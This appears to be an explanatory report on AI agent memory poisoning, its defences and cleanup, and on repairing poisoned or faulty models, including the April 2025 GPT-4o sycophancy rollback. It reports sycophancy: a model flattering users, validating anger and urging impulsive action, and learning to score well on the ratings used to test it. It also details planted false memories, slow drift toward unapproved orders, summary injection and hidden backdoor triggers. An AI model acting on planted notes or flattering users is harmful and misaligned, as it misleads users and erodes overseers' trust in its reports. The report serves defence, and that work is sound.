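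TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a scheme from the security company Forcepoint that adds a risk score to the label. Phrases such as "from now on" and the sudden appearance of an unfamiliar company or contact raise the score. Notes about payments, bank details or security contacts get extra weight whatever their source. If a new note contradicts an old one, the system holds the new one back until the user confirms it. The assistant should not be able to retrieve a note on hold, although this means it will also ignore a genuine change of flight until the user responds.

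Asking the user to confirm a note works only if they can see what they are approving. A "yes" in the conversation is weak evidence of consent, because the user may have meant it as an answer to something else. A separate button, displayed with the note and its source, is safer. Operators should reserve these requests for doubtful notes, because people who see ten a day will probably stop reading them.

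Another rule is that the assistant may take facts from outside content but not instructions. This blocks an instruction on a web page to recommend a company, but it does not block a false fact. The rule also depends on labeling outside content correctly. The advertising links that Microsoft (2026) found put their instructions into the user's own message, so the operator has to label text that arrives through a link as outside content.

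### Scoring notes by source and type

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tested rules of this kind on a simulated office assistant whose memory held 32 emails and calendar events from one working week. An outside attacker then sent the assistant a false claim, such as a new email address for a colleague, so that it would later send the colleague's mail to the attacker. The researchers ran each of 16 such scenarios five times with every combination of five memory systems and four language models.

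Without a defence, about 98% of the planted claims entered memory, and about 60% changed the assistant's later behaviour. Torres and colleagues describe the second figure as activation after retrieval, so the share of all attempts that changed behaviour may be lower. PromptArmor, a defence that asks a language model to look for prompt injections, caught 85% of the messages that gave orders but only 6% of those that politely described a new arrangement.

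Their defence, AM-Sentry, offers three policies for saving notes. The mildest asks a language model whether the note is likely to be useful. The middle one asks the model for four scores between 0 and 1: usefulness *u*, reliability *r*, type *t* and origin *o*. It then calculates

U = 0.6u + 0.4r

V = t(1 − o)

and saves the note if U is above 0.4 and V is below 0.6. The type score is 1.0 for an instruction, 0.7 for a workflow, 0.1 for contact details and 0 for a fact. The origin score is 1.0 for the user, 0.8 for a colleague, 0.5 for a client and 0.2 for an untrusted sender.

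An instruction from an untrusted sender therefore has V = 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.8, and the policy rejects it. If the same sender gives a false email address for a colleague, V = 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the policy saves the address if it seems useful enough. A workflow from an untrusted sender (0.56) and an instruction from a client (0.5) also pass. An instruction from one of Microsoft's links would score 0 if the system mistook it for the user's own statement.

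The strictest policy uses seven scores, with 1 always the safe end of the scale. It rejects any note that scores below 0.6 on whether it could do harm, for instance by redirecting messages. For the others it calculates

F = 0.6C + 0.4N

where C is the average score for sensitivity and source, and N is the average for contradictions with other notes, instructions, verifiability and future use. It rejects the note if F is below 0.4. A second model then looks for signs that the note has manipulated the first one.

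The table shows how many of the politely worded claims entered memory under each policy. A-MAC is an earlier filter that checks only whether a note will be useful.

| Policy for saving notes | Planted claims saved |
|---|---|
| None | About 98% on average |
| A-MAC | 84% on average |
| Mildest | About 80% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 97% with GPT-5.4-mini, nearly all with Gemini-2.5-Flash |
| Middle | 70–84% with Gemini, 71% at best with GPT, little change with DeepSeek |
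| Strictest | 15% on average with those three models, 77% with Llama 3.1 8B |

The small Llama model had trouble with the format of the long checklist. A second check at retrieval partly made up for this. It drops notes that are irrelevant to the question, contradict trusted information, or contain instructions or unverifiable claims from an untrusted source. With this check and the strictest policy together, the attack succeeded less than 12% of the time on average with the three larger models and 20% with Llama.

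To measure how much the defence hurt the assistant's performance, Torres and colleagues asked it about the simulated week, including meetings that had moved, and gave it tasks to carry out. They scored its answers by F1, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely an answer matches a reference answer. For the memory system A-Mem, the strictest policy or the retrieval check lowered F1 by 0.01 to 0.04 with most models, but F1 hardly changed with DeepSeek. F1 fell more with Llama, because Llama blocked useful notes along with harmful ones. It also fell more for ExpeL, a system that stores records of past tasks instead of facts.

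The loss is small for such a large reduction in successful attacks, but real assistants may not do as well. A week of 32 events contains far fewer unusual but genuine messages than a real mailbox. Torres and colleagues also chose the weights in the formulas by intuition. Their attackers did not know about the defence, and an attacker who knew the checklist could write a message to satisfy it.

### How many notes to retrieve, and whose

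Genuine notes that compete with the false one can give some protection. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, January 2026) showed this with an agent that searches hospital data. The researchers tested MINJA, the attack in which an ordinary user plants records by asking questions. The attacker claimed, in 50 wordings, that one patient's records had moved to another patient's number. The researchers then asked the agent how long the first patient's last stay in intensive care had been, and counted how often it used the wrong patient's data.

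| Records in memory before the attack | Records retrieved per question | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Up to 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six honest ones | Up to 3 | 7% | 0% |
| Six honest ones | Up to 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six honest ones | Up to 10 | 38% | 27% |

Two of the six honest records were about the same patient. The agent ranked records by edit distance, the number of single characters that must change to turn one text into another. An honest question about a patient is closer to another honest question about that patient than to one that also contains a second patient's number. The honest records therefore tended to fill the three places. Increasing the number of attack questions from two to four made no significant difference.

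When the agent retrieved ten records, it could include all six honest ones and all four from the attack. Even then, the attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded less often than with an empty memory, which suggests that correct examples help even beside poisoned ones. An operator can reduce the risk by retrieving fewer records, although the assistant will miss some useful ones.

Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to be much harder in a real hospital with millions of records. Their experiment used six records, one pair of patients and one question, so it gives limited support for this. A new patient has no genuine records to compete with the false one. In Torres and colleagues' tests, a week of ordinary mail in memory did not prevent the attack.

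All the staff using the hospital agent shared one memory, which let one user mislead another. Shared memory also puts privacy at risk. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) rates the danger of leaking one user's data to another as highest when several users share a store. Where users don't need each other's notes, the software should search only the current user's notes. Asking the model to ignore other people's notes is weaker, because it has already read them. Where staff do need to share, the operator can keep new notes private until someone has reviewed them, though this delays useful information.

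### Trust scores and age

Sunil and colleagues also tested a defence that gives every record a trust score between 0 and 1. A guard model first screens the user's question for suspicious phrases. After the agent answers, the guard checks whether the agent's code is safe and relevant to the question. The system lowers the score for each failed check and saves the record only if the score is high enough. It can also run the code again in isolation, compare the answer with the known correct one, and search for typical wording of the attack. A working hospital could not make that comparison, because it would be asking the agent for answers it did not already have.

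At retrieval, the system reduces each score according to the record's age. It excludes records below a threshold and ranks the rest by both trust and similarity to the question. One simple way to reduce a score *t* after *a* days is

trust after a days = t × 2^(−a/h)

where *h* is the number of days in which trust halves. If *h* is 90 and the threshold is 0.5, a record that starts at 1.0 lasts 90 days and one that starts at 0.6 lasts about 24. The trouble is that a true note about an allergy fades just as fast as a false one, and a false note from yesterday can outrank a correct one from last year. Age is a better guide for travel plans than for allergies, and a system can let the user renew a note by confirming it.

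The researchers sent 101 attack questions to agents based on two models. With GPT-4o-mini, the defence was too strict. It scored all 23 candidate records at 0.4 or lower and rejected them, including the harmless ones, so it kept useful records out of memory along with false ones. This step blocked only two of the attack questions, and the guard had probably stopped many of the others earlier.

With Gemini-2.0-Flash, it was too loose. It accepted 82 of 151 candidates, 54 of them poisoned, and gave every accepted record the maximum score of 1.0. Reducing trust with age would not have helped much, since the poisoned records started at the maximum and would have been among the last to expire.

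Sunil and colleagues conclude that operators need to set the threshold carefully, but these two results came from different models with the same threshold. With Gemini, no threshold could have separated the poisoned records from the harmless ones, because all of them had the same score. Any threshold between 0.4 and 1.0 would have given the same result. The researchers suggest a better remedy, which is to use a database that the agent cannot alter to check any claim that a patient's number has changed.

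Scoring notes one at a time can also miss notes that, according to *MemPoison*, look harmless when the system saves them and become harmful only when it retrieves them together. *DriftGuard* (2026) tries to measure how much each retrieved note contributes to a change in the agent's behaviour, instead of judging how suspicious the note looks. An operator could do something similar by comparing answers generated with and without a note, but testing each note takes extra computing time.

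### What a memory may not authorise

Some false notes will get through, so an assistant should not do anything consequential based on a memory alone. It can use a note to suggest a supplier, but it should take the bank details from the company's records and ask the user before it pays. *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit* (d'Oleire Uquillas) describes a hypothetical assistant that is given a credit card to book a flight and buys a yacht because of something someone once said on Discord. A spending limit or a confirmation screen would stop that purchase even if the false memory went undetected.

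Access to a reliable source can also keep a false note from causing a wrong answer. Arora and Menon, in *An RL Framework for Persistent Memory Attacks on LLM Agents*, trained an attacker that became good at getting false notes saved and retrieved. The agent it attacked could look up the true value with a tool, and it often answered correctly even with the false note in its context. An agent can check an email address against a company directory this way, but it may have no record of a user's taste in hotels outside its memory.

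An operator can also watch the order of an agent's actions. *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection* (Leong, 2026) studied agents that retrieve email addresses from memory with a visible tool call. For an attack to succeed, the agent had to call the memory tool before the email tool. A monitor can pause an email that follows this sequence and ask the user about the address. But some systems load notes into the context automatically, so they make no memory call that a monitor could detect.

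### Why checks of single steps miss slow drift

Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague at the University of Regina examined 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on agents with memory. The attacks were of four types: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggers and slow drift. In an article published by Stuff, the colleague reports that drift and backdoor attacks could pass checks of individual steps until their effects appeared in later interactions.

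Slow drift is hard to catch because there may be no single step that is clearly wrong. Suppose an assistant that buys office supplies saves these notes over a month:

1. The user liked the quote from supplier X.
2. The user usually buys from X.
3. The user does not need to see other quotes when X has the item.
4. Orders from X do not need approval.

A check that compares each note with the previous one finds only a small change each time, but comparing the last note with the first shows that the assistant has gone from remarking on one quote to ordering without permission. Drift can also happen without an instruction. The survey mentioned above describes memories that become biased because the agent keeps reading one-sided sources.

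The risk also did not rise steadily in the simulations. Some attacks looked less worrying at one stage than at the stage before but later succeeded, so a tester who stopped when the behaviour improved would have reached the wrong conclusion. The researchers recommend testing whole sequences of interactions. An operator can likewise compare the memory store with a copy from a month ago as well as with yesterday's. *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026), a Russian news report on the study, notes that simulations cannot show how common such attacks are in practice.

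### Finding a false entry and everything derived from it

When someone discovers a false note, deleting it immediately is tempting but can make its copies harder to find. A safer order is:

1. Stop the assistant from saving new memories, and keep a copy of the store where the assistant cannot read it.
2. Find the false entry, its source and the date on which the assistant saved it.
3. Find every summary, note, skill or file that the assistant derived from it.
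4. Delete the entry and what was derived from it, and remove or block the source so that the assistant cannot save it again.
5. Start a new session and check both the answers and the notes that the assistant retrieves.

Searching for the attacker's exact words may not find the poisoned entry. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that memory systems may summarise, compress or rewrite what they store. The search should therefore include entries on the same subject, even if the wording differs, and should cover the memory store itself as well as any summary shown to the user.

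To trace the copies, an operator needs a log of which notes each session read and wrote. Let D₀ contain only the false entry. The operator then repeats this step:

Dₖ₊₁ = Dₖ together with everything written in a session that read something in Dₖ

The search ends when a step adds nothing new. The result will include some harmless notes, because a session can read a false note without using it. It can also miss some copies, because a memory system may merge entries when it updates its store, as Yang and colleagues point out. A false note can then end up inside an older one that the session never read, so the log has to record merges too. A merged note can also contain true information, so the operator may have to rewrite it from the original conversations instead of deleting it.

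Without a log, the operator has to review everything the assistant wrote on the same subject after the false entry appeared. If that is too much to review, the operator can restore the store from a copy made before the entry appeared, which is quicker but loses every genuine memory saved since the copy was made.

The final check should include both direct and open questions, because the chatbot that Atkins and colleagues tested repeated one planted claim far more often when the question was open. The check fails if the chatbot still retrieves the false note, even if its answer is correct.

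### An entry that survives in a summary

Suppose an assistant reads a cooking page on 3 March and saves the note "water boils at 90 °C at sea level". On 10 March the user asks for help with a dinner. The assistant retrieves the note, works out that food will cook more slowly in cooler water, and recommends longer cooking times. It saves a recipe sheet with these times to the user's files and, at the end of the session, writes the summary "When this user boils food, allow a third longer than the packet says."

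The user notices the false figure on 12 March and deletes the note, so a search of memory for "90 °C" now finds nothing. But the summary still contains a conclusion drawn from that figure, without mentioning the temperature or the page it came from. When the user asks on 20 March how long to boil pasta that needs nine minutes according to the packet, the assistant retrieves the summary and answers twelve.

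With a log, the operator can see that during the 10 March session the assistant read the false note and wrote both the summary and the recipe sheet. The operator deletes the summary, corrects the sheet and checks whether the assistant read either of them in a later session. The operator also has to block the page or mark it as unreliable. In a new session, the assistant should then answer "nine minutes", and the notes it retrieves should not mention longer cooking times.

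Attackers can use summaries in the same way. According to the Russian report, researchers at Unit 42, a security team at Palo Alto Networks, used prompt injections to change the session summaries of an agent built on Amazon's Bedrock service. The summaries then carried the malicious instructions into later sessions.

### What the delete buttons leave behind

The providers' help pages show that a delete button usually covers one kind of record.

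Deleting a chat in ChatGPT or the current version of Claude does not delete the memories saved from it. If a user deletes a saved memory in ChatGPT, the original chat and any copies elsewhere remain. Google keeps chats that its reviewers have read even after the user deletes them.

Not all of this leftover data affects later answers. A chat that Google keeps for its reviewers is a privacy concern, but it can't distort the assistant's answers unless the assistant can read it or Google trains on it. A copy in ChatGPT's file library can distort ChatGPT's answers directly.

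An operator that runs its own memory system also has to deal with other copies of a false note. The search index may hold the note's text or embedding separately from the main store, so the operator has to delete it from both. Restoring a backup can bring the note back, but the operator can keep a list of deleted entries and delete them again after every restoration. The operator may be unable to remove the false information from emails the assistant has already sent or files it has shared.

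Deletion is least effective once a developer has trained a model on the conversation. Removing every copy can keep the false boiling point out of future training data, but it does not change the weights of a model already trained on it.

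## Noticing a harmful change and going back to a clean model

When training on user data has changed a model's weights for the worse, the operator has to notice the change before it can repair the model. This can be difficult even without an attacker, because users may like the new behaviour. OpenAI had this problem with an April 2025 update to ChatGPT and published two accounts of what its checks had missed.

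### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version turned out to be sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

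The new version combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI trains these updates by reinforcement learning and scores each reply in several ways, such as whether it is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight of each score affects what the model learns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest reply gets a main score 0.2 higher than a flattering one, but a user rating 0.5 lower. If the ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest reply scores higher overall by 0.06 (0.16 minus 0.10). If they make up 40%, the flattering reply scores higher by 0.08 (0.20 minus 0.12), even though the ratings themselves are unchanged.

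OpenAI believes something like this happened. It thinks the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the effect because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. It called this an early assessment and did not measure how much each change contributed. In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

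Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on prepared prompts covering maths, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But OpenAI judged the A/B test partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to the training. A model trained to earn good ratings will tend to do well on a test that counts them, even if it has become worse in other ways.

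No test in the release process measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a release focused on harm by malicious users. The only warning came from expert testers who had talked with the model at length. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the good results from users and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

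OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. Users posted screenshots of the model's extravagant praise, as CNN (2025) reported, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the operator's instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. On Monday it started a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. The system prompt was quicker to change because it is only text, but it has less effect on a model's behaviour than further training.

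OpenAI then promised to treat problems with personality, reliability and honesty as reasons to block a release, even when the test results look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its testers' impressions, let some volunteers try new versions early, and announce small updates along with their known faults.

### Whether the flattery went away

The rollback removed the new version but didn't give users a model free of sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) mentions that the company also adjusted the system prompt of the older version that stayed in service, so that version presumably needed some correction too. After the rollback, a CNN reporter asked ChatGPT whether she was a god, and it answered that no evidence supported this in a literal sense, which is encouraging but only one example.

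For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training. On a fixed set of prompts, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better). In early tests with real users, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones.

These reductions are large, but a fall of 69% still leaves almost a third of the sycophantic replies. OpenAI also compared GPT-5 with the latest GPT-4o, not the version it withdrew in April. It does not state whether it used different graders for training and testing. If it used the same one, GPT-5 may have partly learned to avoid what that grader classifies as flattery.

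Outside observers were less satisfied. The blogger thezvi noted the change in *GPT-5s Are Alive* but thought the sycophancy "still isn't great". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had told Fortune (2025) that the April model clearly broke the company's written rules for its models. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, he argued that the missing tests were only part of the problem and asked what they would have shown if OpenAI had run them.

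A later update dealt with a related problem, how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. This reduction cannot be added to the one in sycophancy scores because they measure different things.

### Four ways to notice a change

An operator can keep a fixed set of test prompts and run it on every version before release. To guard against the false boiling point, the set would include the boiling-point question in several wordings. The operator should add new prompts after each incident, so that the same fault cannot return unnoticed. The prompts also have to stay out of the training data, or the model may learn the expected answers. The main weakness of a fixed set is that it covers only problems somebody has thought of. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI had many test prompts but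 none for sycophancy.

The results are more informative when the operator compares two versions on the same prompts. OpenAI did this with the August and October 2025 versions of ChatGPT's default model. Small differences need many prompts, however. If a fault appears in a share p₁ of replies from the old version and p₂ from the new one, with *n* replies from each, the standard error of the difference is approximately

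√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

Suppose 5% of the old version's replies and 7% of the new version's are sycophantic. With 1,000 replies from each, the standard error of the difference is 1.1 percentage points, so a two-point difference could easily be chance. With 4,000 from each, it is about 0.5 points, and chance is an unlikely explanation. The operator should also compare each new version with one from several months earlier. Ten updates that each add half a point would double a 5% rate, even though each would pass a comparison with the version before it.

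With a staged release, the operator gives the new version to perhaps 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, and can stop at any stage. This limits the harm and exposes the model to situations that no tester would have invented. But OpenAI's A/B test was a small staged release, and it failed because the company measured the wrong thing. Users' approval cannot reveal a fault that they enjoy, so the operator also needs to check a sample of the replies for specific faults.

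User reports can reveal problems that the operator did not think to test for, as the screenshots of ChatGPT's praise did, but they work best when a fault is easy to see. Someone who doesn't know the boiling point of water can't tell that an answer of 90 °C is wrong, and a programmer may never notice that the suggested code is insecure.

A fault report is more useful if the operator saves the model version and the retrieved memories with it. The operator can then repeat the conversation in a new account without memory. If the fault recurs, its cause is probably in the weights or the system prompt, but if it disappears, a planted note in memory is more likely. The two causes can also combine, since OpenAI found that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse.

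### Why a backdoor with an unknown trigger gets past all four

A test prompt reveals a backdoor only if it happens to contain the trigger. If the trigger occurs in a fraction *q* of ordinary prompts, the chance that a set of *n* test prompts contains it is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a trigger appears in one prompt in a million, a set of 10,000 test prompts has about a 1% chance of containing it. If the attacker has invented a phrase that nobody would type by accident, the chance is practically zero. Comparing model versions on a set without the trigger does not help, because the clean and poisoned models give similar answers to those prompts.

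A staged release fails because the attacker can wait until the model has reached everyone before using the trigger. Even if users accidentally typed the trigger in one of every million conversations, five million trial conversations would include only about five odd replies, too few to affect any average. Users are also unlikely to report the problem, because usually only the attacker knows the trigger.

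Some backdoors have triggers that ordinary people use, such as the name of a popular kettle brand. Owners who mention the brand will get the wrong boiling point, and some may complain. The operator may find such a backdoor by breaking down test results and complaints by subject. If the trigger is a secret phrase, the operator usually has to learn of the attack some other way. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) mention tip-offs and close inspection of a random sample of the training data in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*.

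### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

Suppose an operator saves a checkpoint after every update. Poisoned ratings enter the training data for update 12, and the operator discovers the planted behaviour after update 20. The last clean checkpoint is from update 11, and returning to it discards nine updates, including any safety fixes in them.

The operator cannot keep updates 13 to 20 and subtract only update 12. As Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, explain, training is incremental, so each change to the weights depends on all the earlier ones. If θₖ is the weights after update *k* and Dₖ is the data used for it, then

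θₖ = θₖ₋₁ + change(θₖ₋₁, Dₖ)

The poison in D₁₂ alters θ₁₂ and, because each update starts from the previous model, every later model up to θ₂₀. To recover the later improvements, the operator has to repeat updates 12 to 20 from θ₁₁ with cleaned data.

To clean the data, the operator has to delete the attacker's ratings from update 12, then search the later data for both the attacker's accounts and the planted claim. The same accounts may have contributed to later updates. From update 12 onwards, the poisoned model was also talking to honest users, and their conversations may have become training data. If the model told an honest user that water boils at 90 °C and that person pressed thumbs up, training on that rating would teach the false figure again.

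An operator may be unable to repeat the updates exactly if each one needs data from the current model, as at Cursor. The saved conversations came from the poisoned versions, and the repaired model might have answered differently. The operator may then have to give up the nine updates and collect new data.

Finding update 12 is relatively easy once the operator has a prompt that brings out the behaviour. The operator can test a checkpoint near the middle, discard the half that cannot contain the change, and repeat. With 20 updates to search, this takes at most five tests, as long as the behaviour stays in the model once it has appeared. But some poisoned ratings may have entered earlier without visible effect, so it is safer to go back to the last checkpoint before the first suspicious rating, even if the next few versions seem to behave well.

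The number of updates at risk depends on how often the operator trains. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back only one update, starting four days after it began releasing it. In that time, a service that trains a new version every five hours, like Cursor's Composer, could have trained 19. Such a service has to keep its checkpoints long enough to go back that far.

### Tracing a bad answer to its training examples

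If the operator has one harmful answer but doesn't know which training data caused it, it can try to work backwards with influence functions. These estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular answer without retraining the model thousands of times. For a training example *i* and an answer *t*, the score is

score(i, t) = ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(i)

L is the loss, which is small when the model gives an answer a high probability. ∇L is its gradient, which lists how the loss would change with a small change in each weight. H, the Hessian, describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. If both gradients correspond to similar changes to the weights, the score is high, meaning that training on *i* made the answer *t* more likely.

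Li, Li and colleagues (2024) found that such scores often fail to pick out poisoned examples. (They print the formula with a minus sign in front, but their description of the results fits the version given here.) Their method, Δ-Influence, measures how the scores change when the link between the poison and the harmful answer is broken.

They worked with image classifiers, so the "answer" was a label such as "dog" that the poisoned model wrongly gave to an image. They replaced this label with a random one, altered the image (for example, by blurring or rotating it), and recalculated every training example's score. The scores of the poisoned examples fell sharply, because those examples had taught the model the original wrong label. Most clean examples showed no consistent change. Li and colleagues repeated this with several alterations, flagged the training examples whose scores fell by more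 than a set amount nearly every time, and retrained the model without them.

Delta-Influence was tested with ResNet18, a small image classifier, on two collections of 50,000 training images. The tests used three attacks, which poisoned between 0.25% and 1% of the images. In all six combinations of attack and collection, retraining reduced the attack success rate to below 5%. The best of the other methods did so in three. A later test with larger images gave similar results.

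Most of the images the method flagged were clean. In one test it found all 500 poisoned images, but only 13.3% of the images it flagged were poisoned, so it also removed about 3,260 clean ones. This did little harm to the retrained model because plenty of similar images were left. Removing too many clean images can reduce the model's accuracy, though. In the test with larger images, the retrained model was 79.7% accurate after Delta-Influence removed about 900 clean images, and 68.7% accurate after a simpler method removed about 3,000.

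The number of poisoned examples found can also be misleading. One attack altered images almost invisibly and left their labels correct. On one dataset, Delta-Influence found only 19.4% of the altered images, yet removing them stopped the attack completely. Removing the other 80.6% instead left the attack fully effective, so the few images that the method found had evidently done nearly all the damage.

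The ResNet18 model in these experiments has about 11 million weights, while a large chatbot may have billions and may have been trained on many millions of conversations. The method has to estimate each training example's influence on the answer, so the computation grows with both the size of the model and the number of examples. A chatbot's answer is also a long text, and it isn't obvious what should replace the random label. An operator could substitute the correct boiling point for the false one, but Li and colleagues did not test this. Roger Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC, the estimate on which Delta-Influence builds, to large language models in 2023, so such scores can be calculated for them. It is still unknown whether these scores are accurate enough to find a few hundred poisoned ratings.

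Delta-Influence must also start from an example of the harmful behaviour. A user's report about the kettle would provide one. If a backdoor has a secret trigger, the operator has no example to trace until someone discovers the trigger.

### How much of the poison retraining has to leave out

Researchers usually judge other kinds of unlearning against retraining without the poisoned data. Retraining works if the operator knows which data to leave out. Goel and colleagues tested what happens when the operator knows only some of the poisoned data.

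Researchers added a small patch of white pixels to 500 of 50,000 training images and gave them all the same wrong label, so the trained model gave that label to any image with the patch. They then retrained the model after removing 10% of the poisoned images, then 20%, and so on. Retraining didn't help until they had identified and removed at least 80% of the poisoned images. At 80%, 100 poisoned images remain, or 0.2% of the training data.

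Swapping the labels of half the images in two similar classes, such as cats and dogs, gave a different result. The more of these wrong labels were removed, the more retraining helped. This makes sense because many correctly labelled cats and dogs remained, and removing wrong labels gave them more weight. In the backdoor attack, no clean image contained the white patch, so nothing in the remaining data contradicted the backdoor.

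The size of the attack also matters if a backdoor needs a certain number of examples. Suppose that *n* poisoned examples entered the data and that the model can tolerate up to *m* without learning the behaviour. The operator then has to find at least this share of them:

1 − m/n

For illustration, if *m* is 100, the number of poisoned examples that failed in Souly and colleagues' pre-training experiments, the operator would have to find 60% of 250 poisoned examples, 90% of 1,000, or 99% of 10,000. Goel and colleagues saw similar trends after poisoning only 0.2% of the images, or about 100, so *m* must have been lower for their image models. Li and colleagues found that another image attack survived unless they removed nearly all the poisoned examples.

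Goel and colleagues experimented on small image classifiers, but retraining any model on data that still contains poison can teach it the harmful behaviour again. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) makes the same point about retraining when some manipulated data remains unidentified. One approximate method did remove the white-patch backdoor when Goel and colleagues had identified only 10% of the poisoned images, but it reduced accuracy on other images and did not help with the swapped labels.

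They also assumed that the operator finds a random sample of the poisoned examples. In practice, an operator may find every rating from one careless user and none from a more careful one. The operator can use the known examples to search for similar ones, but Goel and colleagues warn that this may be impossible when there are few known examples and the manipulation is subtle.

An operator who cannot find the individual ratings behind an attack may do better to remove a whole category of conversations. If the attack concerned one brand of kettle, the operator could drop every conversation about kettles since the first suspicious rating. Li and colleagues' results suggest that losing some clean examples does little harm when many similar ones remain. The loss is more serious for an obscure subject, where the discarded conversations may be the only source of correct information.

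### Retraining only part of the system

Bourtoule and colleagues designed a training method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) to reduce the computation needed for retraining. It divides the training data into parts called shards and trains a separate model on each. To answer a question, the system combines the models' outputs by taking a majority vote or averaging their probabilities. When someone wants a record deleted, the operator retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

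The method also divides each shard into slices. Training starts with one slice and adds the others one at a time, saving a checkpoint before each addition. If a record to be deleted is in the last slice, the operator can return to the checkpoint saved before that slice was added and repeat only the last stage of training. The operator could therefore put its least trusted data in the last slice, where removing it requires the least retraining.

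For a single deletion, 20 shards reduce the retraining to about a twentieth. But if the operator has to delete *K* records that are spread at random over *S* shards, the expected number of records on which it has to retrain, out of *N*, is

N(1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ) − K

The term (1 − 1/S)ᴷ is the chance that a given shard contains none of the *K* records. With 20 shards and 60 deletions, this is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, so the operator retrains on around 95% of the data. This agrees with Bourtoule and colleagues' finding that the savings disappear at about three deletions per shard.

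With 250 poisoned records, the chance that a given shard has none of them is 0.95²⁵⁰, or about one in 370,000. The chance that at least one of the 20 shards has none is about one in 18,500. The operator would have to retrain practically everything, so sharding would not have reduced the work.

Sharding by user can avoid this, because it puts all the records from one account in the same shard. The table applies when the operator assigns accounts to the 20 shards at random.

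| How the 250 poisoned records reach the shards | Expected number of shards affected |
|---|---|
| Each record separately | 20.0 |
| By user, from 50 accounts with 5 records each | 18.5 |
| By user, from 13 accounts with up to 20 records each | 9.7 |
| By user, from 5 accounts with 50 records each | 4.5 |

A strict cap on the ratings accepted from each account makes an attack harder, but a successful attack then uses more accounts and so affects more shards. With a cap of five ratings per account, sharding by user has almost no advantage over random assignment.

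Operators could instead group accounts by how likely they are to need deletion. Bourtoule and colleagues simulated a company with users in three countries, where people in one country asked for deletion far more often than people in the others. Putting users with similar deletion rates in the same shards reduced expected retraining but lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.4%. A chatbot operator could keep new and unverified accounts in a few shards. The researchers warn that such grouping can make a model less fair, for instance if people from one population ask for deletion more often because the system serves them badly.

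SISA may also limit an attack before anyone discovers it, since a majority vote can overrule a few poisoned models. Random assignment might stop some attacks, because spreading 250 poisoned records over 20 shards puts only about 12 or 13 in each, which may be too few to create a backdoor. But Bourtoule and colleagues designed the method for privacy and explicitly excluded poisoning, so they tested neither possibility. SISA also cannot repair a model trained on poisoned records until the operator finds those records.

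How much accuracy falls depends heavily on the task. With 20 shards and 50 slices, retraining was 4.63 times faster for eight deletions from a data set of purchases, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. For ImageNet, a large collection of images in 1,000 classes, retraining after 39 deletions was only 1.36 times faster. The share of images with the correct label among the model's five best guesses fell by 19 percentage points, because each model was trained on too few examples of each class.

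Starting all the models from one already trained on public data reduced this loss. In a test with ten shards, accuracy was only about four points below that of a single model. An operator could shard only the user conversations it uses for fine-tuning, though this would not help with poison in the pre-training data. The operator would also have to run several models for every answer and combine their predictions word by word. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) still uses small image classifiers, so the method would still need to be tested on a large chatbot.

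## Repairing a model without retraining it

Retraining a large model takes time and computing power, and going back to the last clean checkpoint may discard many updates. An operator who wants to avoid these losses may try to repair the model already in service. The quickest repairs change only the text that goes in or comes out and leave the model's weights alone.

### Instructions, filters and further safety training

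An operator can add a sentence to the system prompt within minutes, for example that water boils at 100 °C at sea level. The model then receives the correct figure at the start of every conversation, but the false figure it learned in training can still influence its answers. OpenAI first responded to GPT-4o's flattery by changing the system prompt, then rolled the model back. A prompt change does not alter the weights, so the false figure can return if a business customer writes its own system prompt or a developer fine-tunes a new model from the same weights. The operator also has to know what the fault is, so it cannot use this method against a backdoor that nobody has found.

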